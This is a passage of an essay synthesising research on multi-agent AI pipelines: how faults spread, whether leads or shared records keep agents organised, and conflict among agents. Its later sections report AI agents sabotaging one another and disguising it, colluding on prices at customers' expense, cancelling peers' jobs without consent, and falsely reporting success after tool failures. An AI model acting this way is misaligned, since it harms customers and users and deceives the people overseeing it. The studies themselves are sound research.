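Chen and colleagues planted a fault themselves so that they would not have to guess at its cause. They first isolated a decision that every lead makes, which is how to handle a task (call a tool, run code, split the task up, or reason about it). They wrote 26 test tasks with an agreed right choice. In 16 of them the labels attached to the task pointed to that choice, and in the other 10 the labels were missing or misleading. A router that followed fixed rules about labels got all 16 right and all 10 wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 26 right. A simple program that compared the words of each task description with typical descriptions got 92% right, including all 10 with missing or misleading labels. The router failed because it used only the labels and not the task itself, and a lead can avoid that mistake without much intelligence. The test is too small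 and too easy to show how leads choose in harder cases.

The main experiments used a chain of calculations in which each stage depends on the previous result, with one of five faults inserted. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation itself and every run recovered. When an instruction was ambiguous, 30% of runs recovered. None recovered when an earlier value was corrupted, when two results conflicted, or when the agent acted too early. Retrying didn't help with these three silent faults because the faulty input was still there and the agent repeated the error. When the same calculation was reworded as a loan approval, recovery fell to 70% for tool failures and rose to 40% for ambiguous instructions, but the agent still never recovered from the silent faults.

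Faults spread further in longer chains. Apart from tool failures, which never spread, an early fault corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage one. The three silent faults corrupted every later stage. Chen and colleagues admit that this is partly built into the setup, because a stage that must use a wrong number will produce another wrong number.

When the model received the correct earlier value and permission to fix anomalies, it recovered from 67% of the harder faults. With permission but not the value, it recovered from 8%, no better than the ordinary versions. Permission made almost no difference without independent evidence to check against. A lead that has only its workers' summaries also lacks that evidence, unless two reports overlap or it can open the sources.

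In these experiments, a single Claude agent worked through all the stages. The results show how a model treats a faulty input, which is relevant to a worker given a bad brief, but they can't show whether a second agent would have intervened.

### One failure, step by step

Cemri and colleagues show a trace from AppWorld in which a supervisor and its worker, the phone agent, fail together. The supervisor needs contact details stored in the user's phone account, and the phone agent can use the phone's software.

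1. The supervisor tells the phone agent to fetch the contact details and to log in with the user's email address as the username.
2. The phone agent reads the software's documentation, which requires a phone number as the username.
3. It tries the email address anyway, and the login fails.
4. The supervisor learns of the failure but not of the rule about usernames, and it doesn't ask.
5. Further attempts fail, and the run ends without the contact details.

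This failure was visible because a rejected login produces an error message. If the email address had been a valid username for an old account that the user had abandoned, the phone agent would have logged in and returned a list of contacts in the right format. The supervisor would have had no reason to doubt the list, and the user would have received an outdated number, stated confidently. No agent would have encountered an error, even though the brief was bad. *MAESTRO* finds that faulty runs often do complete without any error signal. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a real run on a forecasting question in which agents worked in sequence, with no lead, and arrived at a confident probability although none had checked the evidence it received from earlier agents.

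The supervisor and the phone agent were both to blame for the failed logins. The supervisor gave a wrong instruction, the phone agent withheld the rule that would have corrected it, and the supervisor didn't ask. Correcting any one of these mistakes would probably have saved the run. The taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues can record all three because it allows several labels per trace. A scheme that assigned each failure to either the lead or the workers would leave out part of the cause.

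The Shapley value, a standard game-theory method for dividing a joint result, averages what each contribution adds over every order in which the contributions could arrive. Here, whichever correction comes first saves the run, and the others add nothing. Each of the three corrections comes first in a third of the orders, so each mistake gets a third of the blame. The lead made two of the mistakes, so it gets two-thirds. But if we count agents instead of mistakes, there are only two, and correcting either one saves the run, so each gets half. The same rule applied to the same trace therefore gives the lead two-thirds or half of the blame, depending on whether the investigator treats mistakes or agents as the parts.

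### Does blame have to belong to one part?

Blaming one part for a failure assumes that the parts are separable, meaning we could replace one, leave the rest alone, and see whether the failure goes away. This works for a machine with a worn bearing and tolerably for a firm, where an auditor can ask whether a competent clerk would have approved the same invoice. It also works for many pipelines, since a developer can give a different model the same reports and see whether it writes a better answer.

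Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use earlier work on comparing designs to point out a difficulty with such swaps. If two arrangements differ in both their structure and the information their agents receive, no difference in results can be credited to structure. Similarly, a lead that misjudges two conflicting reports may have judged poorly or may have lacked the passage that would have settled the matter, and only a swap that holds the information constant can show which. The two researchers held information constant in a comparison of five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 prediction-market questions, with web search turned off. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

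Some failures persist whichever single component is replaced. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues for human checks on autonomous systems, notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed. In debates that Pitre and colleagues ran, 3.6% of groups began with a correct majority but ended with a wrong answer. Groups overrode a correct minority in 13.5% of debates, and did so more often when they were larger, from 11.4% with three agents to 17.7% with seven. An agent that defers to the majority is not obviously reasoning badly, since majorities are often right, but in these cases the group lost a correct answer that one of its members had.

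A defender of the organism view could build on this. A herd's milk yield is the sum of its cows' yields, so the herd does well when each cow does well. But a heart in fibrillation stops pumping even though its muscle cells keep contracting. If a group can fail while each member does its job, then its success depends on a relation among the members and not just on the members themselves, and that kind of dependence is part of what we mean by calling something a whole.

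The objection is that such failures require only that the parts affect one another. Two careful motorists can collide at a crossing without signs. A heater and an air conditioner set to different temperatures can run all day in the same room, each working as designed. Nobody would call either pair an organism, and the remedy is a road sign or a single thermostat. Pipelines seem similar. In trials by Cemri and colleagues, clearer roles and a changed structure raised ChatDev's results by up to 15.6%. They conclude that many failures come from organisational design, and compare them to disasters in organisations full of capable people.

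It can also be impossible to divide a failure neatly between the lead and the workers, even when neither affects the other's performance. Suppose a pipeline succeeds only if the lead plans well and the workers search well, and each happens half the time, independently. The pipeline then succeeds in 25% of runs. Raising either rate to 80% adds 15 percentage points, but raising both adds 39, which is nine more than the two separate gains combined, and those nine points can't be credited to either improvement alone.

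A single model can fail in the same way. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 studies of agents, reports that agents that can do the parts of a task often fail at the whole. In one test, GPT-4 produced acceptable travel plans 0.6% of the time, though it met individual requirements far more often. If one model can do every part and still fail to combine them, the same pattern in a team is weak evidence that its members have fused into a single entity.

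The objection succeeds against the argument from failure, but it doesn't show that pipelines lack integration. Integrated wholes such as organisms can also have faults that better design fixes, as when a pacemaker corrects a patient's heart rhythm.

How a group responds to a failure is better evidence of whether it is organism-like than the failure itself. Pitre and colleagues found reasoning errors in 35% of successful debates and the same share of failed ones, but failures to recover in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. Tissues in a body respond to damage elsewhere in it, so a group whose members adjust when any one of them makes a mistake would be more like a body than a group that passes mistakes along uncorrected.

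Pipelines have some of this, but mostly in one direction, with the lead correcting the workers. Zhu and colleagues saw leads notice something odd in a worker's response and rearrange the remaining work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as lead, scored 97 out of 100 at detecting and recovering from workers' errors, though it completed only 29% of whole tasks. None of the four studies measured how often workers correct the lead. In the AppWorld trace, the phone agent had the information it needed to correct the lead but followed the bad instruction anyway, though that is one run with an old model.

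An experimenter could measure how often workers correct the lead by using the method of Chen and colleagues, but planting the fault in the lead's brief instead of in a worker's input. Some workers would hold evidence against the brief, as the phone agent did. The experimenter would count how often they reported it and how often the lead then changed the plan. In a control, the experimenter would tell workers outright to report anything that contradicts their instructions. If workers corrected the lead only in the control, the repair would be something else the designer had arranged. If they also did so unprompted, they would be helping to keep the lead on course, which cows don't do for a farmer.

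## Does the order come from the lead or from shared records?

A group of agents can stay organised with no lead, or with a lead that nobody corrects, if every agent can see what the others have done through a shared record such as a database or task list. Many pipelines have both a lead and a shared record, so their results don't show which one keeps the work in order. Cases in which developers changed one and left the other roughly alone are more useful, and several appeared in 2026.

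### Two proofs of one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents finished formalising a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Their earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the system that solved the problem, adds that the agents duplicated work.

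The Prove2Me system keeps a graph of mathematical statements. If an agent has to prove statement A and sees that it follows from B and C, it adds B and C to the graph and links them to A. Other agents can search the graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on, so one might take B and another C. Once B and C are proved, so is A. No agent has to keep the whole project in its context window or assign the next task. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so agents can work in parallel without editing the same ones, and each statement has a plain-language description that helps agents find results to reuse.

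Using Prove2Me, dozens of agents completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with about 6 billion output tokens. The proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, describes several cases of agents adjusting to one another. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's argument, and the second agent checked the point, agreed and dropped its planned route. On the fourth day, an agent examined a lemma that another had estimated would take a few days, and found that its proof needed a theorem the project had estimated would take months. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Workers that see only their own briefs could not do any of this.

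The switch to Prove2Me was not a controlled experiment, since the software around the agents changed as well. The researcher in charge also still set priorities occasionally, for instance by asking for Mazur's theorem, one of the main steps, to be finished soon. But people wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. The failed attempts broke down because agents lost track of the project's state, which the graph stores, so the shared record probably explains most of the success.

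Anthropic then tried a much larger team without Prove2Me. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as before. The new proof was a seventh as long. This time the team had a hierarchy, with one lead and 999 helpers. The lead was instructed to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were instructed to expect work from the lead and check with it if a task was unclear. No researcher steered the run, though the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to keep going. The agents also shared a general-purpose database, which they used to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work.

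Too much else changed to credit the lead with the improvement. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, while the August model was roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. Anthropic also gave them 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved. The 59 milestones are a large part of the plan that a lead would otherwise have to write.

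The November run was shorter partly because it used more agents. Its thousand agents ran for 28.7 hours, a total of 28,700 agent-hours. The August team would have needed about 109 agents to reach that total in 11 days. If "dozens" means fewer than that, the November team used more agent-hours and wrote far fewer tokens per agent-hour. Its lower token count is therefore probably due more to the newer model and the material supplied at the start than to the size of the team.

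The prompt shows what Anthropic asked the lead to do, which may not be what kept the team in order. In a team with both a lead and a database, helpers can follow the lead's assignments or choose their own tasks from the database. To separate the effects of the lead and the database, an experimenter would have to give the same 1,000 agents the same statements and database, but no lead.

### Groups that had a record and no lead

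Smaller projects have come closer to that comparison. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used no orchestrating agent. Each agent decided what to do next, usually picking the next most obvious problem, and claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that stored the code, forced the second to choose another. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working kernel for the Linux operating system.

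For most of the project the agents could find separate tasks without help, because the compiler was failing hundreds of independent tests and each agent could take a different one. The Linux kernel was a single giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the bug had to involve that remainder, so different agents could hunt for different bugs in different files. Carlini also gave some agents ongoing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation. The project had no lead agent, but Carlini re-divided the work when the agents couldn't.

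Anthropic compared agents that shared a record with agents that did not, in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. In one version, 45 agents with identical instructions reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum, and another agent ruled on each submission. In the other, agents worked alone on parts of the code that the experimenters had assigned in advance. Using the Mythos Preview model, the group with the forum found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of the group's finds were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable for the tokens they used.

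The two sets of findings had only 12 flaws in common. The agents in the group divided the work without anyone assigning roles. They built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and searched where they expected to find the most. The experiment can't show how much of this division of labour came from the forum, because the agents in the group were also free to search anywhere.

### From a shared file to planners

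The coding-tool company Cursor started with a shared record and no lead, then abandoned the arrangement. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin explains that agents of equal rank read a common file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated their own status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor reports elsewhere that the design failed quickly.

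Carlini's agents also used locks, and theirs worked. One difference is that each of their locks covered a single task, so an agent that held one too long blocked only that task, whereas Cursor's lock covered the file that all coordination depended on.

Cursor fixed the locking problem by letting agents read the file freely and rejecting an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was sturdier, but a worse problem remained. The agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work, and work continued for long periods without progress. A shared list can show that a hard task is still open, but the task will stay open if every agent prefers an easier one.

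So Cursor divided the agents into planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which each carried out one task without coordinating with the others. A planner could start more planners for particular areas, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems. Such a team wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in close to a week. Lin gives no scores for the flat design and the hierarchy on the same task, so the size of the gain is unknown.

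Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, written after a second round of work, reports that the hierarchy had problems of its own. Some planners had no information about each other and built the same component in different ways. Others had that information but undid each other's changes in the same files. When two workers' changes collided, one worker typically overwrote the other's changes or abandoned its own.

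Cursor kept the planners and workers and rebuilt much of what lay between them. Agents now record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision carries a reference to the document, which the compiler checks. A neutral agent settles colliding changes. The agents also write their own "Field Guide", a folder of notes whose index every new agent receives at the start, within a limit on its length. To compare the old and new versions, Cursor had both rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same amount of time. The differences were largest with the model Grok 4.5:

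| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test suite passed | stopped before two hours, with changes out of control | 80% after four hours |
| Colliding changes | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Collisions in the worst single file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The old version sometimes did well with other combinations of models. After four hours, its runs ranged from 11% to 77%, and the new version's from 73% to 85%. Both versions had planners in charge, so a hierarchy alone did not prevent disorder. But the improvement can't all be credited to shared records, because Cursor made a dozen changes together, including better planning. Planners now make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and must ensure that no two branches of the work decide the same question.

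### Experiments with more held fixed

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, more directly compared a system that has shared records but no lead with one that has a lead but no shared records. Their system, ScaleMAS, uses identical agents that have no roles and never message one another directly or assign one another work. When an agent finishes a piece of work, it publishes a short message to a common store, citing any earlier messages the work builds on. Agents can search the store or open particular messages. A search returns a fixed number of results however large the store becomes, so an agent in a group of 100 reads no more per search than one in a group of five.

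Search results depend partly on how often other agents have cited a message. Each message *m* has a weight *s*, which starts at zero. When a new message cites it, the weight rises:

*s* ← *s* + *α*(1 − *s*)

At every step the weight also shrinks to *γs*, where *γ* is slightly less than 1. For example, if *α* were 0.2, three quick citations would raise the weight to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. If *γ* were 0.99 and the message then went uncited for 100 steps, its weight would fall to about 0.18. The search engine adds this weight to a score for how well the message's words match the query.

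The lead-based system in the comparison was AOrchestra, in which a main agent splits the task and each worker reports back once. With the same amount of computing, ScaleMAS scored higher on all four sets of tasks, which covered web research, proofs in Lean, software bugs and a search for contradictions planted in technical documentation. In trials where agents dropped out at random, AOrchestra lost more than half its score when each agent had a 20% chance of missing any given step, because nothing could proceed without the lead. ScaleMAS still worked when the chance was 80%. Saving the lead's plan for a replacement to read could protect a pipeline, but the saved plan would then be a shared record.

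Qi and colleagues also removed communication from groups of four ScaleMAS agents running on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved or of planted contradictions found.

| Arrangement | Web research | Lean proofs | Software bugs | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents share one store | 55.1 | 42.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 |
| Each agent reads only its own messages | 46.8 | 38.0 | 71.6 | 6.6 |
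| No store | 38.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 8.1 |

Some of the benefit comes from an agent's own notes, since an agent that can search them usually does better than one without notes. Reading one another's messages accounts for about half or more of the total gain. In web research, the share of correct answers that relied on a key document found by another agent and never opened by the answering agent rose from 9% with two agents to 24% with eight. This is direct evidence that workers used what other workers had learned without a lead to pass it on.

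A shared record can also be of little use. In DeLM, another system in the comparison, agents write into a common context that they all read in full. With each system using about 20 million tokens per web-research question, 16 DeLM agents answered 26% correctly and eight ScaleMAS agents answered 60%. Removing the citation weights from ScaleMAS cut its eight-agent score from 60.0% to 40.8%. Agents need a way to find the few useful entries and some sign of which ones others have relied on.

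The contents of the record matter just as much. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested several ways of organising agents on planning problems such as moving a company to a new security system. In the best arrangement, agents took turns in a fixed order, read everything their predecessors had finished and chose their own roles. With 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, this arrangement scored 0.875, compared with 0.767 for a coordinator that assigned the roles. In a smaller trial with a weaker model, agents that all decided at once and saw only a history of the roles in earlier tasks scored 0.503, compared with the coordinator's 0.640. They duplicated roles because they couldn't see what the others were doing.

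Dochkina's coordinator did only part of a lead's job. It assigned the roles in a single call, and the others then worked in parallel, but it did not combine their results. Another model graded the answers, which had no single correct solution. The winning arrangement is also slow, because 16 agents take longer working in turn than in parallel. Still, assigning roles is the part of the job that people most often mean by direction, and letting every agent see finished work replaced it successfully.

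Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, varied the amount of central control in 15 steps, with the same model and the same five available agents. At one extreme, a lead planned the whole request, chose workers and reviewed their results. At the other, each agent decided whether to do the work, split it or forward it to another agent. In between, a coordinator split the request into units and sent each to the lead's team or to the leaderless agents, with a probability the experimenters set. An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of six tests, which might suggest that a balance of control and freedom works best.

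Some settings show otherwise, because they separate splitting the request from choosing who runs the pieces. The columns below give accuracy in per cent. In the first and last columns, the request stayed whole. In the middle columns, the coordinator split it into small units and sent nearly all of them to one side.

| Test | Whole request, lead | Split, lead | Split, no lead | Whole request, no lead |
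|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| AIME | 61.9 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 48.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, agents with experience of BBH | 66.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, agents with experience of MMLU-Pro | 70.5 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 64.3 |
| RBench-T | 55.8 | 63.3 | 69.8 | 55.4 |
| SMFR | 24.3 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 4.2 |

Splitting the request helped the lead's team on every test except AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. With the request split, having a lead changed accuracy by less than seven points on every test except BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Peng and colleagues say the gains may come from the split, but they can't isolate its effect because how the system carries out the work and combines the results also changes. The lead's 21.7% on BBH looks more like a defect in that one arrangement than a general drawback of central control.

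The two MMLU-Pro rows also show how stored records might affect the choice of specialists. MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions on many subjects, and the agents started with stored experience of earlier tasks. When that experience came from BBH, the lead and the leaderless agents chose very different kinds of specialist, with a difference of 0.583 on a scale from 0 (identical choices) to 1 (no overlap). When the experience was more relevant, coming from other MMLU-Pro questions, the difference fell to 0.015. This is a single comparison, and similar choices did not bring equal accuracy when the request was not split up.

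### What a lead adds to a record

In most of these cases, agents could divide a list of ready-made tasks among themselves, so a lead adds little by assigning them. The hard part is making the list. Carlini made it with a new test, Anthropic with 59 milestones, Peng and colleagues with a coordinator, and Cursor with planners. The August Fermat team is the exception, since its agents split statements themselves as they worked. This is unusually safe in mathematics because an agent that splits A into B and C can prove in Lean that A follows from them, so separately made pieces are sure to fit. Software has no comparable guarantee that two halves of a program will fit, and Cursor's planners, working separately, produced three SQL packages where one was enough.

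A lead may also help by insisting on hard or neglected work. Cursor's flat group had no one to do this. In August, the researcher's rare messages to the Fermat team served much the same purpose.

Anthropic's game-building swarms already had a shared record, so they test what a lead adds to one. Naming an agent chief executive made little difference. Anthropic attributes the bad games to the models' poor taste, and a chief executive running on the same model has the same taste, so putting it in charge gives it authority but no better judgement than the others. The result is evidence against the idea that a hierarchy produces order by itself, but it is little evidence about a lead that knows more than its workers.

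Lin compares the agents' habit of leaving notes for their successors to stigmergy, the way ants and termites coordinate by changing their surroundings, which then guide the next insect. The comparison fits several of these groups and helps explain how they could stay in order without a director, as insect colonies do. Carlini's agents went to tasks whose tests were failing and moved on when the tests passed. The weights in ScaleMAS behave much like a scent trail, which grows stronger as more ants use it and fades when they stop.

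But ants evolved to lay and follow trails, while in every one of these projects people designed the record and the rules for using it, often after watching a simpler version fail. So even without a lead, a record can carry a good deal of direction from the people who designed it, much as the farmer's fences keep a herd in order while the farmer is away. Unlike cows, which add nothing to a fence, agents write the record's entries, and other agents change course because of them, as when the Fermat agent dropped its route after a peer's objection.

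An experimenter could repeat the wasp researchers' queen-removal test on the November team by stopping the lead after ten hours and leaving the database running. If the helpers kept splitting statements and claiming the pieces, the lead mattered about as little to their daily work as a honey-bee queen does to her foragers. If they finished the open tasks and then stalled, the team depended on its lead to find work, even though the helpers could divide it among themselves.

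## Is there conflict inside a directed team?

Queller and Strassmann classify groups by how much their members cooperate and how much they conflict, and a directed pipeline seems to have as little conflict as any organism. Its workers get their goals from the lead, each exists for a single subtask, and none has a lasting interest to defend. A honey-bee worker gains by raising her own sons, but a pipeline worker reading Chilean law gains nothing if the one reading Japanese law fails. On this argument, the parts of a pipeline have no conflicting interests, so it already meets the low-conflict half of the definition of an organism.

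Workers get most of their goals from the lead. The November Fermat team ran this way, and Martin describes its hierarchy as the only structure Anthropic gave it. But workers also have aims from their training, such as not helping with a crime, and they can pick up others from a web page or a user who writes to them directly.

Most workers also stop after one report, which removes some causes of conflict, since an agent that will never meet the others again has no past grievance against them to act on. But workers in agent teams last longer, and some products run for weeks.

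The premise about lasting interests is the weakest, because conflict doesn't require them. Two agents can work against each other in pursuit of aims that last one afternoon.

A team may also avoid conflict because of the environment it works in. Each agent in the Fermat team worked in its own virtual machine, on its own branch of the code. A classifier checked every command before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions. A helper with a reason to spoil another's work would have had few ways to do it, so we could learn little about the helpers themselves from an absence of sabotage.

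### Parts that cannot quarrel

If all three premises were true, the argument would prove too much. The pistons and valves of a car have no interests, so they have no conflict of interest, and nobody takes this as a reason to call the car an organism. Probability theory makes the objection more exact. The weight of low conflict as evidence depends on the ratio

P(low conflict | organism-like) / P(low conflict | managed aggregate)

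If the parts of a team cannot conflict, low conflict is certain whether the team is an integrated whole or an aggregate. The likelihood ratio is 1, so observing low conflict is not evidence for either hypothesis. Now suppose the parts could conflict and had some reason to, and that 90% of integrated groups but only 30% of aggregates would show low conflict. The ratio would then be 3, and low conflict would be modest evidence of integration.

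Defenders of the two-axis chart can reply that an organism needs close cooperation as well as low conflict, which is why a clone of ordinary aphids counts only as a simple group. Bourke likewise defines an individual as a discrete entity whose interdependent parts coordinate to pursue common reproductive goals, with little conflict among them.

This reply excludes aphids more easily than cars. A car's parts depend completely on one another and move in close coordination. Only the reproductive goals in Bourke's definition clearly exclude the car, and they would exclude every pipeline too. If the definition is to exclude the car but leave the question open for agents, cooperation has to mean that a part helps another when it could have done otherwise, and changes its help as the other's needs change. With that meaning, the reply defends the chart, but the argument from low conflict still fails.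 A pipeline whose workers cannot conflict has to qualify as organism-like through cooperation alone, and workers with no information about one another have little chance to cooperate in this sense.

Agents can avoid conflict and still barely cooperate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams of 4 to 16 agents that shared an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. Each agent worked for a different researcher. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 never cancelled or shrank a peer's job without consent, but they achieved only 30% of the value of the best possible plan. A single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

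A group can also be organism-like when its members have nothing to fight over, as the clonal cells of a young body show. Bourke adds that conflict became possible as bodies grew, because more cell divisions brought more mutations, some of which could cause cancer. Bodies then had to keep this conflict in check. A body can keep working after some of its parts acquire reasons to defect, whereas a car's parts never have such reasons. Testing whether a group of agents can also keep working despite conflict requires giving them a reason to fight.

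### Three copies, three instructions

Anthropic did this in the August 2026 experiment that produced the truces and tournaments. It modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of one model each had their own virtual machine, and a fourth machine ran a program's Python server code. Each copy had to convert that code to a different language. The copies had no lead, and at first they didn't know about each other. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

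Only one language could win, so the copies had incompatible aims from the start. Each copy quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own. Some disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one agent gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or stayed unsettled, which Anthropic attributes to the models' repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions clashed and asked a person to step in.

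Agents that shared one model still came into conflict when their instructions differed. The 98% figure measures how the conflict ended, not how much of it there was. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. An observer who scored such a group early in the run would have placed it near the lion and the gazelle.

At the end, the same group would score low on conflict but not necessarily high on cooperation, because an agreement to stop work also counted as a truce. Most truces therefore probably moved the agents towards the simple groups on the chart, alongside the aphids. The potential conflict remained because the instructions still clashed.

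Agents with opposed instructions do not always fight. Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same goods, bought at the same wholesale price, with each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. All the sellers could gain from high prices, whereas only one agent could get its preferred language. Whether agents with conflicting interests fight depends partly on whether some outcome suits them all, and here that outcome came at the customers' expense.

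### What a lead changes

A lead with all three requests could have prevented the turf war by picking a language or asking the users to choose, but a lead can do this only for requests that reach it. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) presents 155 coding problems in which different people make requests of different agents, with no orchestrator and sometimes with conflicting specifications. Someone would have to collect these requests before a single agent could take them on.

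A lead can also create the conflict. If it tells one worker to convert the server to Rust and, several rounds later, tells another to keep it in Python, the workers will have the same cause for conflict as Anthropic's three copies. A worker's own brief won't reveal the contradiction.

Paliskara and colleagues tested what a lead adds when the agents' aims differ from the start. They gave their Claude teams an extra agent that had no jobs of its own. In some runs this lead alone could start or cancel jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. Since even a lead that could only advise helped, the teams had probably lacked a common ranking of the jobs more than they lacked an authority.

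A second test supports this. Four agents each wanted to get their own user's repair into a software release before a deadline, and there wasn't time for all four. Teams without a lead achieved 81% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. Teams achieved 97% with both models when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead began by dropping the last repair on the list. But Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead.

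Models from OpenAI and Qwen were more aggressive over the token budget. They cancelled or shrank peers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5, as counted by a Claude model acting as judge. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, though this is only a correlation. An agent that cancels a peer's minor job to free tokens for an important one works against the peer but may help the group, as honey-bees do when they destroy one another's eggs, although the users whose jobs were cancelled would probably have objected.

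### Error, divergent subgoals and opposition

In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, groups of personal assistants filled a shared food order or arranged a booking, and one user had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model, at least one assistant made a change that went against the request. Letting only a lead place the order made little difference. When Opus 5 teams that had failed tried again, they honoured the request 47.4% of the time with such a lead and 45.5% without one.

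Much of this apparent conflict probably arose because agents hadn't read their messages. The request had gone to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of episodes, but it had entered that agent's context in only 47% to 67%. Assistants honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had entered their context and 19% to 36% when it hadn't. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded on the second attempt.

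An agent that overrides a request it hasn't read makes an error, because it would have acted differently with the same aims and better information. By contrast, agents with divergent subgoals each do what their briefs require, but their results diverge, for example if one worker is told to cut the cost of a plan and another to make it safer. Opposition further requires one agent to push an outcome away from where another is pushing it, as Anthropic's three copies did.

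If the biologists' definition of conflict is adjusted for agents that don't reproduce, only opposition counts as actual conflict, and errors never count. Two workers with different subgoals are in potential conflict if each would hold to its own goal against the other's. If both would accept the same balance of, say, cost and safety, they face only a trade-off.

### Workers that report success falsely

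False reports are hard to classify because the same words can come from an error or from opposition. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define the behaviour without mentioning motive. If *g* is the goal, *τ* the record of what the agent did and *R* its final report, an upward deception occurs when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

where Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The report describes a success, in other words, and the record shows a failure.

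One study tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which something essential was missing or broken. In one set, the tool for reading a necessary file didn't work. GPT-4.1 answered without mentioning the problem in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate, and Kimi-k2 did so in 97.5%. In another set, the agent couldn't open the right file but could open one with a similar name, and GLM-4.5 used the substitute without saying so 90% of the time. The agents reported to a user rather than a lead, but a lead is in much the same position because it usually sees only the worker's report.

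These agents had evidence that a step had failed, so not reporting it was more than a slip, though it may not amount to opposition. An agent that treats the question as the real task, and the file as only a means to an answer, has a different subgoal from the user's. The false reports were also more frequent when the task demanded a strict output format. A lead that requires a fixed format may therefore encourage them, since a multiple-choice answer leaves no room to report that the file wouldn't open.

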